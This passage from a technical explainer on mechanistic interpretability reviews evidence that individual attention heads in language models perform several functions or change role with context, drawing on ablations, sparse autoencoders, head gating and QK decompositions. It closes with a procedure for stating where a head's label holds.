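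The most common behaviour was attending to a few preceding tokens. The next most common were inactive rows, in which the head attended to the markers for the start and end of a text, and rows that fitted none of the definitions. About 87 per cent of rows at line breaks followed by three or seven spaces fitted none of the definitions. The researchers believe, from reading examples, that in most of these rows the head attends to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

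They then wrote prompts to elicit three of the behaviours. At the position where the behaviour occurs, they replaced the head's attention pattern with one that puts all the attention on the start token.

| Behaviour | Correct token ranked first: intact / ablated (%) | Probability of correct token: intact / ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93 / 25 | 0.28 / 0.09 |
| Attention to deeper indentation | 100 / 4 | 0.55 / 0.11 |
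| Attention to recent tokens | 100 / 80 | 0.87 / 0.40 |

The same replacement at any other position in the induction prompts lowered the probability by less than 5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the head is polysemantic, meaning it performs several unrelated functions on different inputs. However, the replacement removes all of the head's ordinary attention at one position, so it doesn't prove that attention to the expected target was what mattered. Prompts written to display a behaviour also don't show how often the model depends on it in ordinary text. The sorted rows are better evidence of frequency, but they leave a large remainder unexplained.

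### Active and dormant heads

Some heads have one known function and are inactive when it isn't needed. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head active on a token if it adds substantially to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little. Their main example is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. On Wikipedia articles it attends mostly to the first token, which serves as a sink, but on code from GitHub it attends to many other positions. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions significantly worse on code but had little effect on Wikipedia text.

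Ran-Milo compares this head with the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. A single token activates the apostrophe head, whereas the known trigger for the Llama head is a kind of text. The ablation shows that the model uses the Llama head on code, but it doesn't show what the head computes there.

Comparing two kinds of text will not find every head whose role changes with context. In the same layer of Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found that head 28 is more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub. Head 20 is active on some inputs and dormant on others, but they saw no difference in its activity between the two sources. Its average scores on Wikipedia and GitHub could therefore be nearly equal, in which case only the spread of scores within each source would reveal the change.

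A head can also switch roles from one token to the next. Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which the next character usually depends only on the current one. After three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character instead repeats the one before the trigger. The trained head attends to the previous position at the triggers and mostly to the start token everywhere else. Its previous-token score on such text would therefore mostly reflect how common the triggers are.

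### Three behaviours or one general function

Luger and colleagues re-examined two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had studied on narrow tasks. The first is an early-layer head that helps to compute the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad sample of text, it also did two other things:

- The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and the head attends from the second to the first. In 1776, it attends from "776" to "1".
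- The head attends between the pieces of longer words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

These three behaviours covered most of the examples studied. Two of them usually involve attention to the preceding token, so the head's previous-token score would be somewhat high on ordinary text but low on random tokens.

To check whether the head itself treats the cases differently, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They took the query-key pairs for which the head's output was largest and applied PCA separately to the queries, keys and outputs. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots.

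Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses rather than a test. Behaviours may separate along directions that vary a lot but have no effect on the attention score. They may also separate only in directions that the first few components leave out, so a plot without clusters doesn't prove that a head has one function. Digits and line breaks are so different that many heads might separate them, so a useful control would be to plot the same pairs for another head in the same layer.

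A more direct test would be to build three heads that each perform one of the behaviours and check whether together they reproduce the original head. Luger and colleagues propose this test but have not run it. They did find an unexpected limit to one well-understood behaviour. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits years up to 1999 the same way. Neither the example texts nor the breakdown of attention scores into features had revealed this cut-off.

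The second head looked like a specialist in multiple-choice questions, where it finds the correct answer and copies its label, but none of its strongest examples in the broad sample were multiple-choice questions. It was also active in a sentiment classification function and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a query feature that is active when the model is about to produce some content matched a key feature that marks content as relevant, and the head copied what it found. PCA showed one continuous cloud.

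Whether this is one function or many depends on how general a description one accepts. The features differ completely from case to case, and the query feature for multiple-choice answers never occurs with the key feature for sentiment, which favours several functions. But the head's key matrix brings the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, although these are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, and this supports a single function. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most closely linked to a year feature all concern years.

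Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single function, but they are not fully convinced. They analysed only a few examples and lack a description precise enough to check against every text. The description "copies relevant content" would fit many heads, so it's hard to see what observation could count against it.

The two cases also differ from polysemantic neurons because a head can write in many directions, so it can perform unrelated functions and still keep their outputs distinguishable. A neuron writes in only one direction, and later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head keeps its outputs distinguishable without help from other heads.

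### Induction heads that respond differently to context

A head can keep the same general function while context changes how it performs it. Yamagiwa and colleagues scored heads in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens, and heads 5.1 and 5.5 scored almost the same, at 0.94 and 0.93. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* varies the number of repeated tokens before the target. Head 5.1 scores below 0.3 with one repeated token and above 0.7 with two or more, while head 5.5 already scores about 0.7 with one.

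The difference also appears in natural text. The paper takes passages in which at least two tokens repeat and replaces the earlier of the two with a random token, so only one still matches. Head 5.1's average induction score falls from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scores 0.43. The usual test doesn't show this difference because nearly every token in the second copy follows a long stretch of repeated text.

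Repeating a text more than twice reveals further differences between induction heads. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Head 1 attended mostly to the most recent earlier copy, head 6 to the first, and head 4 about equally to all of them. Head 7 also used all the copies but attended to the surrounding tokens as well as the expected one. A score that counts only attention to the expected token in the most recent copy would rank head 4 far below head 1, although both attend to tokens that induction predicts.

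When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third copy, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they showed three scrambled versions of the phrase three times each, in mixed order. Head 7 attended to all the earlier versions at first, but after three passages it attended mainly to the version that matched the current one. They suggest that this change is a form of learning, perhaps driven by prediction errors.

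The evidence for learning is weak. In the example order (A, B, A, C, B, C, A, B, C), only one of the first three passages has an earlier match, so a head that simply compares several preceding tokens would have had little chance to show a preference by then. The tests also covered only variations on one phrase in one layer, without any ablations, so it's unclear how much these preferences affect the model's predictions.

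### How common are heads with several functions?

The broadest survey covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and people interpret it by reading the texts on which it is most active. The paper joins the outputs of a layer's heads into one vector before training the autoencoder, so each feature direction d_i consists of one slice per head. The share of feature i that belongs to head k is

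h(i,k) = |d_{i,k}| / Σ_j |d_{i,j}|

For every head, an annotator read the ten features with the largest shares and judged whether they were related. Unrelated features counted as evidence that the head had more than one function.

| Judgement of the ten features | Heads | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6 |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8 |
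| More than two groups | 118 | 81.9 |

The paper estimates that at least 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic, counting all but the first 14. If the eight heads with minor exceptions also count as having one function, the share is 85 per cent. The result depends more on how broadly the annotator groups the features than on how those eight heads are classified. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the general subject of the text, but the annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated. The paper says it could also be called a general context head. The answer-selection head presents the same difficulty.

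The paper calls its estimate a lower bound, on the grounds that one unrelated feature is enough to rule out a single function. That claim is too strong, because the autoencoder may have learned misleading features and the annotator may have missed a common theme, as the paper acknowledges. The share h(i,k) comes from the autoencoder's weights alone, so a feature that is almost never active counts as much as one that is active all the time.

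Head 10.2 had features for copying digits, as in a numbered series of images, and for completing web addresses. As an independent check, the head was ablated on artificial datasets for the two tasks, and this increased the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer. The best-documented example of a head with a single role is 10.7, the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied.

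Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, measure something different. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and adjust the gates to improve next-token predictions, leaving the model itself unchanged. They fit the gates twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. If the final gates are G⁺ and G⁻, the scores are

facilitation = G⁻

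interference = 1 − G⁺

irrelevance = G⁺ (1 − G⁻)

A head helps with the task if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and hurts it if the gate stays closed under pressure to open. If the gate opens or closes according to the pressure, the head makes little difference. For example, when G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.05, irrelevance is 0.90.

Nam and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds for each of three kinds of task in four Llama 3 models. Across all tasks, 84.0 per cent of heads scored at least 0.5 on facilitation or interference in at least one seed, but far fewer did so in every seed. The table gives the percentage of heads that facilitated the task in the smallest and largest models.

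| Task | Llama 3.2 1B: every seed / at least one | Llama 3.1 8B: every seed / at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2 / 72.1 | 1.4 / 68.5 |
| Common sense | 3.9 / 56.6 | 18.7 / 60.3 |
| Mathematics | 38.3 / 81.1 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

At most 1.3 per cent of heads in any model interfered with a task in every seed. In the 1B model, 57.2 per cent of heads interfered on syntax in at least one seed, so at least 29 per cent of heads must have received both labels across the ten seeds.

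These figures don't show that heads do different things on different texts, because the model, task and dataset stay the same from seed to seed and only the fitted gates change. If two heads do the same job and the model needs only one, the procedure may keep either, so each head can facilitate in one run and be irrelevant in another without changing what it does. Nam and colleagues similarly conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The figure for "at least one seed" also grows with the number of seeds. A head with a 10 per cent chance of qualifying in each run has a 65 per cent chance of qualifying at least once in ten.

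In a second experiment in the same paper, which does change the input, Nam and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B Instruct simple word tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, using either ten examples or an instruction with one example. They fitted gates on five tasks to preserve performance in one format and destroy it in the other, then tested them on a sixth. With gates meant to preserve learning from examples, accuracy on plurals was 92 per cent with examples and zero with instructions, compared with 98 per cent for both in the intact model. With gates meant to preserve performance with instructions, accuracy fell to zero with examples but also to 21 per cent with instructions. The heads that a task depends on can therefore vary with the format of the prompt, though the two sets are not always separate.

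### Looking for several functions in the weights

A rare function may not appear in any sample of text, which is a reason to look at the weights as well. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, break a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions:

W_Qᵀ W_K = Σ_i λ_i q_i k_iᵀ

A token pair gets a higher raw attention score when the query token matches q_i, the key token matches k_i, and λ_i is large. Cho and colleagues use a language model to describe the texts that match each direction, then test how well the description predicts other matches.

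In head 25 of layer 11 in Llama 3.2 1B, one pair of directions concerns holidays and seasonal events, and the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". Another pair concerns where people or things come from. Setting λ_i to zero for the holiday pair weakened the attention from "pumpkin", as expected from the pair's description.

This links the description to the head's attention, but the experiment doesn't measure effects on the model's predictions. Cho and colleagues also warn that automated methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions, and that one direction may combine several meanings. Every QK matrix of this kind has many pairs of directions, so finding different descriptions for two of them doesn't show that the head has two functions.

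### Stating where a label holds

A researcher can combine these methods to find out where a label applies:

1. Score the head separately on repeated random tokens, prose, code, dialogue and structured text such as lists and questions. Include scores for other patterns and the mean attention to the first token.
2. Plot the scores for individual inputs and for individual query positions. Averaging within a text can hide a switch between tokens, as in Guo and colleagues' artificial task.
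3. Read examples from a broad dataset, including a random selection as well as those with the strongest attention. The strongest examples may all come from one function. Record the share of rows that no proposed function explains.
4. Group the queries, keys and outputs by PCA or a similar method, and use any clusters to suggest functions to test.
5. Ablate the head at positions where each proposed function should matter, with other positions in the same prompts as a control.
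6. Give the label together with the inputs on which the head earned it, the share of positions where it applies and the version of the model. Heads can change function during training.

The number of inputs limits what the first three steps can find. If a function appears in 1 per cent of texts, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37 per cent of the time. A sample needs about 300 texts to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. Choosing texts deliberately can help, but only for functions the researcher has already thought of.

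A suitable label for the invented head at the start of this section would be "attends to the previous token in Python code (0.80) and to induction targets in repetitive lists (0.70); mostly attends to the first token in encyclopedia articles (0.85); not tested on other text". The label "induction head" alone would be wrong for Python code and encyclopedia articles.
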